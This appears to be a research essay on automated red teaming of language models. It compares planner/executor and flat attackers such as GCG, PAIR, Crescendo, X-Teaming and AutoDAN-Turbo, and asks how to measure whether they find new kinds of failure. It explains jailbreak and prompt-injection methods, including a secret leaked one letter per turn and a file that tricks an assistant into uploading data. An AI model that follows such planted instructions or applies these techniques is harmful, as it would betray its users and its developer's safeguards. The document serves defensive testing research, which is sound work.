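# Automated red teams that separate strategy from execution, and whether they find new kinds of failure

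## How two-level and flat attackers work

Automated red teaming uses software to find inputs that make an AI model fail. The software is the attacker, and the model or agent under test is the target. A failure may be a reply that the developer trained the model not to give, such as instructions for a weapon, or an action that serves an outsider, such as sending a user's files to a stranger's server. Developers want to find and fix these failures before release. People first searched for them by hand, and still do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an in-house attacker, gives two reasons for automating the work: human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they yield too few successful attacks, with too little variety, to train a model against.

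A two-level attacker divides the search between a planner and an executor. The planner chooses a strategy, such as a persona and a line of approach, and the executor writes the messages that carry it out. A flat attacker doesn't have this division. Either its designer fixes the strategy in advance, or the strategy develops as the attacker writes.

### Attacks, turns, judges and budgets

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on language models partly by what the attacker controls. Someone who can only type to the system, as any user can, can mount a direct prompting attack. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which gets around the restrictions the system's owner has placed on the model's output. Someone who controls a web page or document that the model will read can mount an indirect prompt injection by planting instructions there for the model to follow while it works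 for somebody else. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to search some files for customer feedback, and one file contains text that imitates the assistant's own reasoning and calls for an upload to an outside address. GPT-5.1 made the upload, while GPT-5.6 ignored the text and went on with the search.

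A turn is one message from the attacker and one reply from the target. In *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for conversational attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the reply as r = M(q | H), where M is the target, q the latest message and H the history of the conversation. In a multi-turn attack, H grows, and the attacker can spread its purpose over many messages that look harmless individually. In a single-turn attack, H is empty, however many times the attacker tries.

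The judge is the model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 pairs of prompt and reply. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often, 88% of the time, but it flagged 16% of the pairs that the humans had cleared. Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, flagged only 7% of the cleared pairs but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they considered an undercount less harmful than an overcount. The same attacks would have had different measured success rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

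The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which at least one attack succeeds within the allowed attempts. Researchers mostly take the goals from a public list such as HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours. ASR@n is the ASR when the attacker gets n attempts per goal. If each independent attempt on a goal has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% for five attempts and 79% for thirty. The same attacker can therefore score more than three times as high just by making more attempts.

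The n in ASR@n can count different things. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) counts each turn of a dialogue as an attempt, so its ASR@5 is the share of conversations in which a harmful reply appears by the fifth turn. For a single-turn attacker, the natural unit is a new prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating separate limits on turns, retries, messages to the target and strategies the attacker may sample.

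### Two flat attackers from 2023

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds a jailbreak from individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the harmful request unchanged and searched for a suffix to append to it. They scored each candidate by the loss L = −log p(y | x), where x is the request with its suffix and y is an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. A low loss means the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that begins this way tends to keep complying.

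There are far too many possible suffixes to test, so the algorithm uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would lower the loss most at each position in the suffix. It shortlists those tokens, computes the true loss for a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, keeps the best swap and repeats the process. To find a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues added up the gradients over many requests and several models.

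GCG's search requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's internal parameters, but the suffixes it finds also worked on models without that access. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. The transferred attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time on Claude. The search operates only on individual tokens, without any hypothesis about why the target might comply, and people usually cannot make sense of the resulting suffixes.

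PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), developed by Chao and colleagues, works with whole prompts and needs only black-box access, the ability to send text and read the answer. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. After each failed attempt, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score, and writes a new version along with an assessment of whether it improves on the last. The attacker model keeps the full record of these exchanges, but the target receives each prompt without that history, so PAIR is a single-turn attack even though it is iterative.

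The researchers ran 30 such loops in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so each goal took at most 90 queries. GCG used about 256,000 in the same comparison. PAIR still had a higher success rate on Vicuna, 88% to GCG's 56%. It reached 48% on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro, but only 4% on Llama-2 and 0% on Claude 2.

PAIR shows that a flat attacker can have strategies. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority and role-play, and the model can change its approach each time it rewrites a prompt. But PAIR has no separate component that holds the strategy and can replace it while another component writes the prompts.

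Neither method is very effective against current models. When Belaire and colleagues ran PAIR against GPT-5.4-mini for five turns, it never succeeded. In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) consider frontier models largely robust to single-turn attacks of this family. In their tests, TAP, a successor of PAIR that explores a branching tree of rewrites, succeeded on 3.1% of goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.8% against GPT-5.4.

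### Three ways to build a two-level attacker

The easiest way to build a two-level attacker is to give two language models different instructions and train neither. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o as the planner and Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model, as the executor. For each goal, the planner writes up to 50 plans in batches and is shown the earlier batches so that it can make the later ones different. Each plan contains a persona, a context, an overall approach and an outline of what each turn should achieve on the way from a neutral topic to the harmful one. The executor writes the messages based on the plan. The planner receives the conversation and the judge's score for each reply, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. If the outline runs out before any reply has scored 5, the planner extends it, keeping the persona and the context.

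Belaire and colleagues use hierarchical reinforcement learning to train both parts of their system, a planner and an executor. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a reward, and in conversation the reward may arrive many turns after the message that made it possible. Because of this delay, the planner learns which moves earn reward over a whole dialogue, while the executor learns which tokens make a good message. At each turn, the planner reads the goal and the conversation and writes a guide, a line of text that sets a style or persona for the next message. The executor receives the guide and the conversation but never the goal.

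The planner's reward is the harm score of the target's reply minus the harm score of the attacker's own message, so training favours innocent-looking questions that get harmful answers. The executor earns a bonus for staying close in meaning to the planner's guide. Without the bonus, it might settle on a single message that works, regardless of the guide. There are two versions of the planner. One writes its guides freely, and the other picks from ten templates and fills in a topic. The template version can arrange strategies in a new order, but it can't use any strategy outside the ten templates people wrote for it.

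In the remaining form, the upper level is largely a library of written strategies kept for use in later attacks. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with an empty library and has an attacker model make unguided attempts, which another model scores. The system then picks pairs of attempts in which one scored higher than the other, and a summarising model describes what the better prompt did differently. The system stores that description under a numerical representation (an embedding) of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. In later attacks, it finds the stored replies most similar to the target's latest one, selects the associated strategies that raised scores the most, and gives them to the attacker model, which writes one new prompt. If the retrieved strategies have all scored badly, the system tells the attacker model to avoid them and try something else.

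Liu and colleagues define a strategy as "the text information that, when added, leads to a higher jailbreak score". A program can apply this definition without human help, but the definition is loose. Two strategies with different names may raise the score by exploiting the same weakness in the target, so a large strategy library does not necessarily reveal many weaknesses.

Each record in EvoFlint's library is a plan for an entire conversation, divided into ordered phases that each have an objective and a number of turns. A language model adapts the plan to the goal by filling in the persona, framing and topic, and the executor improvises within each phase. Scores and transcripts then return to the library, where a model revises and recombines the plans, as Qiao and colleagues describe.

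The upper level can be simpler still, with a random draw in place of a planner. Rainbow Teaming, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes in detail, stores prompts in a grid whose axes are features such as risk category and attack style. Each round, it randomly picks a stored prompt and a set of labels, and a language model adapts the prompt to fit the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack styles come from a list of eight that people fixed beforehand.

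### Turns are not levels

Using a planner and holding long conversations are independent features, but many systems do both, so it is easy to credit one with the effect of the other. An attacker can choose a strategy separately and then send a single prompt, as AutoDAN-Turbo does, or it can talk for ten turns without choosing a strategy at all.

Crescendo, introduced by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, is the clearest case of a multi-turn attack with a fixed strategy. It starts with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for a little more at each turn, referring back to the target's last reply. Their program Crescendomation automates the method by having a language model write each question using that reply and feedback on whether the target refused. Although the questions adapt to the target, the strategy is always gradual escalation.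 Zhang and colleagues accordingly list Crescendo's strategy as fixed and X-Teaming's as dynamic, even though both are multi-turn attacks.

| | Flat | Two-level |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn** | PAIR: one model rewrites one prompt until it works or the budget runs out | AutoDAN-Turbo: a lookup selects strategies from a library, and a model writes one prompt from them |
| **Multi-turn** | Crescendo: one model escalates step by step under a fixed strategy | X-Teaming: a planner writes a plan for the conversation, and an executor carries it out |

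Published comparisons often involve attackers that differ on both dimensions of this table. Rahman and colleagues report an ASR of 94.3% for X-Teaming on GPT-4o against 39.0% for PAIR, but the two differ in turns as well as levels, so the gap cannot be attributed to the planner. Crescendo, which scored 46.0% in the same comparison, is a better match for X-Teaming because it is also multi-turn, though their budgets were not equal.

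More turns do not help every attacker, because a target that can read the whole conversation has more chances to detect where it is heading. When Belaire and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the full dialogue instead of only the latest message, PAIR's success rate fell from about 39% to 23%.

When turns are held constant, the difference between the columns remains. The question is whether choosing a strategy separately uncovers kinds of failure that flat attackers miss, or reaches the same failures in fewer attempts. Suppose a flat attacker breaks a target on 30 goals out of 100 and a two-level attacker on 60. If the additional 30 all come from a role-play that the flat attacker had already used on other goals and would have tried on these given more time, the developer has gained a faster test. If they depend on some property of the target that the flat attacker would not have found however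 long it ran, the developer has learned of something new to repair.

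## What would count as a new kind of failure

A successful attack can have one of three grades of novelty. The lowest is a new instance, which is a known attack with a different goal or wording. The middle grade is a new technique, which is a way of constructing attacks that had not worked on this target before. The highest is a new failure class, in which the attack exploits a property of the target that no known failure exploits, so it should still work after the known failures are fixed.

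### Three leaks of a discount code

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant on a language model. The shop's instructions contain a ten-letter discount code for staff and tell the assistant to keep it secret. A tester asks the assistant to play a manager who is training a new employee, and the assistant reveals the code in that role. Nobody has seen the assistant leak anything before, so this leak is new in every respect, and it becomes the baseline for judging other failures.

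Next the tester asks for a scene in which a pirate reads out the word carved on a treasure chest, and the assistant uses the code as that word. This prompt shares almost no words with the manager role-play, but the leak is only a new instance of the same kind of failure. The tester built both prompts the same way, by setting up a fiction in which a character has a reason to say the code, and both leaks depend on the assistant letting the rules of the fiction override the shop's. Pursuing a new goal with the same method would also produce only a new instance. If the manager role-play also revealed the shop's wholesale prices, the shop would have another leak but would know no more about how its assistant fails.

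Then the tester gives up on fiction and asks for one letter of the code at a time, over ten messages. Dividing up the secret is a new technique, and it probably reveals a new class of failure as well. The assistant likely checks each reply separately against its instructions, and no single reply contains the code. An assistant that had learned to follow the shop's instructions inside every fiction could still make this mistake.

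The "probably" is needed because anyone can see how an attack is built, but the property it exploits is a hypothesis about the target. The assistant may treat the instruction to keep a secret as a ban on certain sentences, and all three leaks may work for that one reason. If so, a single fix would stop them all, and the letter-by-letter leak would count as a new technique rather than a new kind of failure. Or the ten questions might work just as well in one combined prompt, in which case asking them in separate turns wouldn't matter.

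Published counts of "vulnerabilities" or "novel attacks" mix these grades. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) comes closest to the distinctions drawn here. It uses a taxonomy of prompt injections, PIAtlas, that sorts techniques into six classes by the property of the model that each exploits. One class, scenario framing, relies on the model's skill at role-play, and another, obfuscation, relies on the gap between what a defence inspects and what the model can read. The manager and the pirate belong under scenario framing, and the letter-by-letter leak is nearest to obfuscation. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts each combination of consequence, injection method and environment as a unique vulnerability, so an old method with a new consequence adds one to its total.

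The word "novel" can be used even more loosely. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 vulnerabilities in one open-weight model, including "12 novel attack patterns". Expert annotators scored how undocumented each finding was, and a separate metric measured its distance from the seed prompts and from patterns in public benchmarks. A finding can be far from every known prompt and still be a role-play like the pirate scene. The paper also reports findings in all six of its threat categories, which include data exfiltration and deliberate underperformance. Those categories describe what went wrong, so an attacker could cover all six using only role-plays.

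### Missed, or out of reach

When a flat attacker fails to find the letter-by-letter leak, it may have run out of attempts, or it may be unable to find that leak at all. Let p be the probability that one independent attempt produces the leak. If p is one in a thousand, an attacker with 500 attempts misses the leak 61% of the time, and one with 5,000 attempts misses it less than 1% of the time. If p is zero, no number of attempts will produce it. A single run without the leak is consistent with either case. It only puts an upper limit on p, which is about 3/n with 95% confidence after n failed attempts.

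*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) makes the same distinction for fuzzers, which test software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer's effectiveness is the number of distinct behaviours within its search space, and its efficiency is the number it discovers per input. A planner would have to raise effectiveness to uncover kinds of failure that a flat attacker cannot reach.

An attacker has exactly zero chance of finding a failure only if its design rules that failure out. An attacker that sends single messages cannot ask for ten letters in ten turns, and a planner with fixed templates cannot produce attacks outside them. Such impossibility is rare for a flat attacker that writes freely with a language model, because the model normally gives every string of text some probability. Saying that this attacker "cannot" find a failure therefore means that it is unlikely to do so within a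 realistic number of attempts. Running it again with ten or a hundred times as many attempts would test that claim.

### Distance between attacks

Researchers who measure the variety of attacks mostly use embeddings. An encoder turns each attack into a vector of length 1, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For k attacks with vectors x₁ to xₖ, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

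d̄ = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ (1 − xᵢ · xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

It is 0 when all the vectors coincide and 1 when they are all at right angles. Damianakis and Psounis also report the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct attacks, from 1 for identical texts to k for texts with nothing in common.

Rewording and padding can raise this distance without any change of technique. A tester could take k copies of the manager role-play, for which d̄ = 0, and put a different irrelevant remark in front of each. In an idealised case, every vector becomes xᵢ = a·c + b·rᵢ, where c represents the shared attack and rᵢ the remark. If c and all the rᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and a² + b² = 1, the similarity of any two prompts is a², so d̄ = 1 − a² = b². With a² = b² = 0.5, the remarks alone raise the distance from 0 to 0.5.

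Attackers trained with reinforcement learning can learn to score well on diversity while repeating the same attack. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trained attackers for prompt injection and gave some of them an extra reward for diversity. Without that reward, the average embedding similarity between attacks was 0.65. With a reward based on embeddings, it fell to 0.36, and the attacks still succeeded 99% of the time. But when the researchers read these attacks, they found the same core injection each time with a random question in front of it. A language model asked to judge similarity also missed the repetition, and its score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 for the attacks with random questions. An attacker rewarded for low word overlap changed its letter case and wording instead.

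The embeddings of two attacks can also be far apart because the attacks have different goals. To remove this effect, Damianakis and Psounis replace the goal and its associated names and numbers with placeholders before computing the embeddings. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) reports the diversity of attack style separately from the diversity of the attacks as a whole. The two scores can differ widely, and for one trained attacker they were 0.56 and 0.21.

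Embeddings can also err in the other direction. "What is the code?" and "What is the first letter of the code?" are nearly identical, so an encoder would place them much closer together than the manager and the pirate. But the assistant refuses the first question and answers the second, and that answer probably begins a new class of failure.

### Counting techniques against a list

Technique coverage is the share of techniques in a fixed list that yield at least one success. Adding irrelevant remarks to an attack or changing its letter case doesn't raise coverage, because the technique stays the same. The version of PIAtlas that Damianakis and Psounis use lists 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques.

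The techniques in an attack have to be identified independently, because the attacker's own account is unreliable. When Damianakis and Psounis asked a model to write attacks using specific techniques, 78% of the successful attacks showed the technique requested. They therefore labelled every attack from its text alone, using three separate calls to a language model to identify the techniques present. In most comparisons, they counted a technique if at least two calls identified it. They also tested a single call against reference labels adjudicated by one of the researchers. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed labels, was 0.89 out of 1 for techniques and 0.95 for classes. Errors at that rate can matter a lot for rare techniques, though they matter little for common ones.

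High coverage can show that an attacker reaches many known techniques, but not that it has gone beyond them, because a technique missing from the list either isn't counted or is forced by a labeller into the nearest entry. PIAtlas, for example, describes how the text of an injection is built but not where or when the attacker delivers it, so it would not capture the ten-message timing of the letter-by-letter leak. Coverage also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 500 times. Damianakis and Psounis add a measure of how little the techniques in two successes overlap, and He and colleagues compute the entropy of the successes, which is highest when the successes are spread evenly over the categories.

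Coverage grows with the number of successes, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers. Suppose one attacker has 200 successes, each labelled with one technique, and they show 40 techniques in all, 10 of them seen once and 5 seen twice. A rival has 50 successes that show 32 techniques. The raw count favours the larger collection, 40 to 32. Now draw 50 of the 200 successes at random. A technique with n_t successes out of n appears in a random draw of k with probability

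1 − C(n − n_t, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is 25% for each technique seen once and 44% for each seen twice, which together contribute 4.7 techniques on average. The other 25 techniques can contribute at most 25. The expected total is thus below 30, and the rival's successes are the more varied.

Damianakis and Psounis make this correction by averaging over random subsets of equal size. It can mislead when attacks combine techniques, because an attack with five labels adds more labels to a small sample than one with two. It also deliberately removes the advantage of having more successes, which may be real. If both attackers had spent the same amount of money, the one with 200 successes would still have given its developer eight more techniques to work on.

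Scoring by coverage can also be circular. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, AutoPI, writes an attack for each sub-technique in PIAtlas, and they then score it by how much of PIAtlas it covers. An attacker that works from the list will tend to cover it widely, while a rival that found ten unlisted techniques would get no credit for them. The same problem arises with any two-level attacker whose planner chooses from options that resemble the scoring list. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge the circularity and try to limit it with blind labels, equal samples and embedding distances. Blind labels and equal samples still rely on the same taxonomy. By embedding distance, one rival tied with AutoPI over all AgentDojo scenarios under one encoder and beat it under another. A stronger check would score every attacker on a list that none of them had used, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet run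 their system with a second taxonomy.

### The repair test

The shop can test whether the letter-by-letter leak belongs to a new class by repairing the failures it already knows and checking whether the leak still works. It trains a copy of the assistant on many role-play attacks, including the manager and the pirate, each paired with a reply that keeps the code secret. It then tries new role-plays to confirm that the training worked, and repeats the ten-message attack. If the assistant still reveals the code, the training did not fix the weakness behind the leak, and the leak gets the highest grade. If the code stays secret, the leak was a new technique within the known class.

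Damianakis and Psounis collect cases from other work in which fixing one failure did not fix another. In one, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after machine-generated attacks that clustered on two templates were added to a defence's training data. In another, Anthropic trained a model to recognise instructions planted in the results of its tools, and early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. Under the repair test, obeying instructions in tool results and obeying them in pasted text are separate failures. A taxonomy of how text is built could give them the same label, since the planted instruction might be identical in both. When coverage and the repair test disagree like this, the repair test is the better basis for the grade, because it bears directly on what the developer has to fix.

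The result of this test depends on the quality of the repair, however. If the training is too narrow, the assistant may learn only to recognise managers and pirates, and a role-play with an astronaut will look like a new class of failure. Testing the repaired assistant on fresh role-plays helps catch this. Training that is too broad may make the assistant refuse to discuss discounts at all, which stops every leak and makes failures with quite different causes look like the same kind. Ordinary customer questions help catch that problem. A second copy of the assistant, trained for as long on unrelated refusals, would show whether the role-play data mattered or any extra safety training would have had the same effect.

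Replaying an old attack is also a weaker test of a repair than letting the attacker search again. SecAlign, a defence trained on two simple kinds of injection, held up against stronger attacks it hadn't been trained on, so a replay would have put all of those attacks in one class. Damianakis and Psounis note that adaptive attackers later broke its successor. The shop should therefore give the attacker its full budget against the repaired assistant, and count the leak as closed only if the attacker finds no version of it that works.

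Some training schemes repair the target during the search. *Active Attacks* notes that attackers rewarded for diversity often settle on a few kinds of prompt once those earn a high reward, so it gives the target safety training at intervals to make the attacker adapt. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* pairs an attacker that looks for new jailbreak strategies with a defender that learns to resist them. An attack that works after a round of such training has passed a lenient kind of repair test, because it may be an old technique in wording that the training didn't cover.

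### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists estimate how many species a forest survey missed from the number of species they saw only once or twice. Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, treating each generated input as an animal and the program behaviour it triggers as its species. In red teaming, each successful attack can be treated as an animal and its technique as the species.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success shows a new technique is f₁/n, where n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once. For the attacker with 200 successes, 10 techniques seen once and 5 seen twice, this is 10/200, or 5%. If a randomly chosen success had come last, it would have shown a new technique only if no other success shared its technique, which is true of 10 of the 200. The 5% is the chance per success, so if one attempt in twenty succeeds,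 the attacker needs about 400 attempts for each new technique at this stage.

Chao1 estimates the total number of techniques, seen and unseen:

Ŝ = S + [(n − 1)/n] · f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number seen and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Here Ŝ = 40 + 0.995 × 100/10, or about 50, which leaves ten techniques still to find. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound. To see why, suppose technique i turns up λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size. The expected numbers of techniques seen zero times, once and twice are then about Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of Σe^(−λᵢ) and Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ), so the number unseen is at least f₁²/(2f₂) in expectation. The two are equal only when all techniques are equally common.

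Both estimates depend on what counts as a species. If every distinct wording counts as one, nearly all of the 200 successes are seen once and the Good-Turing estimate is close to 100%. If only the six classes of PIAtlas count, all six may have turned up many times, in which case the estimate is zero. Labelling errors also distort the estimates, because a mislabelled attack is easily counted as a technique seen once. If five of the ten rare techniques were mislabelled common ones, the attacker would have shown 35 techniques, Good-Turing would drop to 2.5% and Chao1 to 37.5.

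Small samples make the problem worse. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tested several estimators on fifteen answers by a language model to one question, and the Chao-type estimates were too high. Part of the reason is that they estimate the total number of possible meanings, while the comparison covered only the new meanings that a limited number of further answers would add.

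The mathematics also assumes that successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Repeated answers to a single question nearly meet this assumption. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a related estimator to estimate how many theorems language models can recall, assumes that each item of knowledge appears at its own constant rate. Adaptive attackers violate the independence assumption by design, because they choose what to try next based on what has worked.

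The resulting estimate can be too low or too high. An attacker that stores winning strategies, as AutoDAN-Turbo does, would keep producing role-plays after the manager and the pirate. If all 200 of its successes were role-plays, no technique would have appeared exactly once, so Good-Turing would estimate a zero chance of something new, even though the letter-by-letter leak would still work. An attacker that avoids its earlier strategies can make the estimate too high. If it succeeded exactly once with each of the 34 techniques on a list and then stopped, Good-Turing would give a 100% chance that the next success is new, although the list is exhausted. Chao1 would require dividing by zero.

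In Böhme's fuzzing data, the estimates for six programs became more accurate as the campaigns went on, even though the fuzzer was adaptive. But in one campaign, an extrapolation made after ten minutes predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute. It covered 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to adaptive sampling. His figures also imply that the estimated total number of program paths fell from about 6,370 after twelve hours to 5,408 after a week, by which time the fuzzer had run 973 million inputs. A red team with 200 successes has far less data to average out such errors.

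The estimators are difficult to test because nobody knows the true total for a large program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating artificial programs in which the reachable parts are known, and checking on real programs whether an estimate stays the same when the data are grouped into intervals of different lengths. Red teams could similarly test estimators on targets with deliberately planted weaknesses, and check whether estimates stay the same when successes are grouped by conversation, goal or run. They could also restart the attacker many times with its memory cleared and take one success from each restart. This would make the successes independent again, but it would remove the accumulated experience that some two-level attackers depend on.

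Even a sound estimate covers only what the attacker that produced the sample could eventually find. Böhme states that every statistical claim about a fuzzer holds only for the inputs it can generate. Chao1's ten missing techniques are therefore ones this attacker would find with more time, and the estimate doesn't identify them. If the attacker sends only single messages, they don't include a leak that needs ten turns.

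## What theory predicts about splitting strategy from execution

The target of a two-level attack receives only the executor's messages, not the planner's strategy, and a flat attacker could send the same messages. According to the reach argument, separating strategy from execution therefore adds no attacks that a flat attacker couldn't produce, though it may change how long they take to find.

### The reach argument

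Let h be the goal and the conversation so far, g a strategy and m a message. The planner picks g with probability π₁(g | h), and the executor writes m with probability π₂(m | h, g). The attacker's overall chance of sending m is

π(m | h) = Σ π₁(g | h) · π₂(m | h, g), summed over all strategies g.

The left-hand side does not contain g, so it is a flat policy, a rule that chooses the next message directly from the conversation. It produces the same attacks at the same rates as the planner and the policy that carries out its plans. If the planner keeps one plan for a whole conversation, π₁(g | h) becomes the probability that plan g is in use, given the messages so far, and the equation still holds.

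A flat policy can therefore match any particular two-level attacker. It can also match the best possible one, provided that red teaming is a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, an agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the probabilities of its reward and next state depend only on that state and action. Belaire and colleagues describe red teaming as an MDP in which the state is the full conversation, an action is a message, and the target's reply completes the next state. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that in an MDP a policy that decides afresh at every step can be optimal, so a hierarchy has no advantage in what it can represent.

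A hierarchy can also rule out the best policy. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best policy a given hierarchy allows usually differs from the best policy overall, and that researchers accept this loss because the hierarchical problem is often quicker to solve. Restricting a planner to ten templates can likewise exclude the best strategy while making the search faster.

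### Memory, hidden information and access

The conversation is rarely the whole state, because the target may have a system prompt the attacker cannot read or a filter that blocks some replies. Two targets can therefore give identical replies up to some point even though the attacker needs to send each a different next message. An attacker that remembers everything can work out from past replies which target it probably faces, so hidden information alone gives a planner no advantage, and the difficulty arises only when the attacker also forgets earlier parts of the conversation.

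*Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries objects from two terminals to a base. When one terminal is empty, the robot should switch to the other, but it cannot see either terminal's state from the base. A policy that uses only the current view fails, and splitting it into an ordinary two-level hierarchy is not enough if the upper level also uses only the current view. The researchers solved the task by making the available routines depend on which routine had just ended, which in effect gave the robot a memory.

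When an attacker's context window is too short for a long campaign, either a planner's one-line plan or a page of notes that a flat attacker writes for itself can serve as this kind of memory. Comparing a planner with notes to a flat attacker without them would measure the value of the notes.

The reach argument also assumes that both attackers have equal access to the target. The flat attacker may miss failures for reasons unrelated to the split if the planner receives a judge's score for every reply and the flat attacker receives none, or if only the two-level attacker may hold long conversations. Giving both attackers the same permissions and feedback removes this objection. The objection that budgets are finite is harder to dismiss, because it applies to every real attacker.

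### What a finite budget changes

Suppose a strategy works on 20% of the attempts that use it, but a flat attacker tries it only once in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt then has a 0.0001 × 0.2 chance of succeeding with this strategy, or one in 50,000. If a planner instead chooses among 20 strategies with equal probability, including this one, the chance is 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 100. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the flat attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once with this strategy, while the planner has a more than 99.9% chance.

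| Attacker | Average attempts to first success | Chance of success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, tries the strategy once in 10,000 attempts | 50,000 | 2% |
| Flat, explores more widely and tries it once in 100 | 500 | 86% |
| Planner with 20 strategies, including this one | 100 | over 99.9% |
| Planner with 1,000 strategies, including this one | 5,000 | 18% |
| Planner whose list lacks the strategy | no success | 0% |

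The flat attacker would find this failure 95% of the time with 150,000 attempts, but at a budget of 1,000, it would appear that only the planner with 20 strategies could find it. The planner would still search more efficiently even if the extra model call halved the number of attempts it could make, though the flat attacker gets most of that advantage by spreading its own attempts more widely.

The planner's advantage also depends on someone having put the right strategy on a short list. A longer list is more likely to include that strategy but gives each entry fewer attempts. A planner that writes its own strategies has no fixed list, so its advantage depends on how often it writes the one that works. That strategy could be as rare among the planner's strategies as it is in a flat attacker's messages.

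### The shadow agent

Nachum and colleagues investigated why hierarchical agents succeeded on tasks where flat agents failed, even though a flat policy could have been optimal. They studied two designs. In the options framework, a higher policy picks one of several lower policies, called options, to control the agent for the next c steps. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the higher policy gives a single lower policy a goal state to move towards. A planner that picks from templates resembles the options framework, while one that writes guides for an executor rewarded for following them is closer to a goal-conditioned hierarchy.

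The agent in all four tasks was a simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze, it had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it had to push an obstacle aside to reach its target, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it had to push a small block to a set location. Over 10 million training steps, the hierarchical agents did well and the flat agents made almost no progress.

The researchers tested four explanations for why high-level actions help an agent. The explanations differ in which feature of those actions matters and in whether it helps the agent learn from experience or collect better experience.

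| | Easier training | Better exploration |
|---|---|---|
| **High-level actions last many steps** | H1: rewards pass back through fewer decisions | H2: a random choice persists, so it carries the robot further |
| **High-level actions have a meaning** | H3: the value of moving to a place is easier to learn than the value of a joint torque | H4: random variation tries out places instead of joint movements |

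They first varied the number of steps a high-level action covers, separately for training and for exploration, from a standard setting of ten for both. Training over single steps hurt most in AntMaze and AntPush, but among multi-step settings, longer ones had no clear benefit. Longer actions during exploration tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Neither effect was large enough to explain the gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

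The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent beside the hierarchical one. The shadow learned from 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. If hierarchy mainly helps exploration, the shadow should do about as well as the hierarchical agent, because it can learn from what that agent found. If high-level actions make learning itself easier, the shadow should do worse.

The shadow agent performed comparably in AntPush, AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, and slightly worse in AntMaze. It needed multi-step rewards, which count the reward from several consecutive steps in each update, and three steps worked best. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without the borrowed experience still made almost no progress. AntMaze is also the task where longer exploratory actions made no difference, so some of the benefit there may have come from training.

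The shadow experiment still relied on the hierarchy for exploration, so Nachum and colleagues also built two exploration methods without a higher policy. Explore & Exploit switches at random between an agent trained on the task reward and an agent trained to reach randomly chosen goals. Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents on the task and picks one at random to act for several steps. Both performed about as well as the hierarchical agents, except Explore & Exploit in AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble in AntPush. Keeping one agent in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

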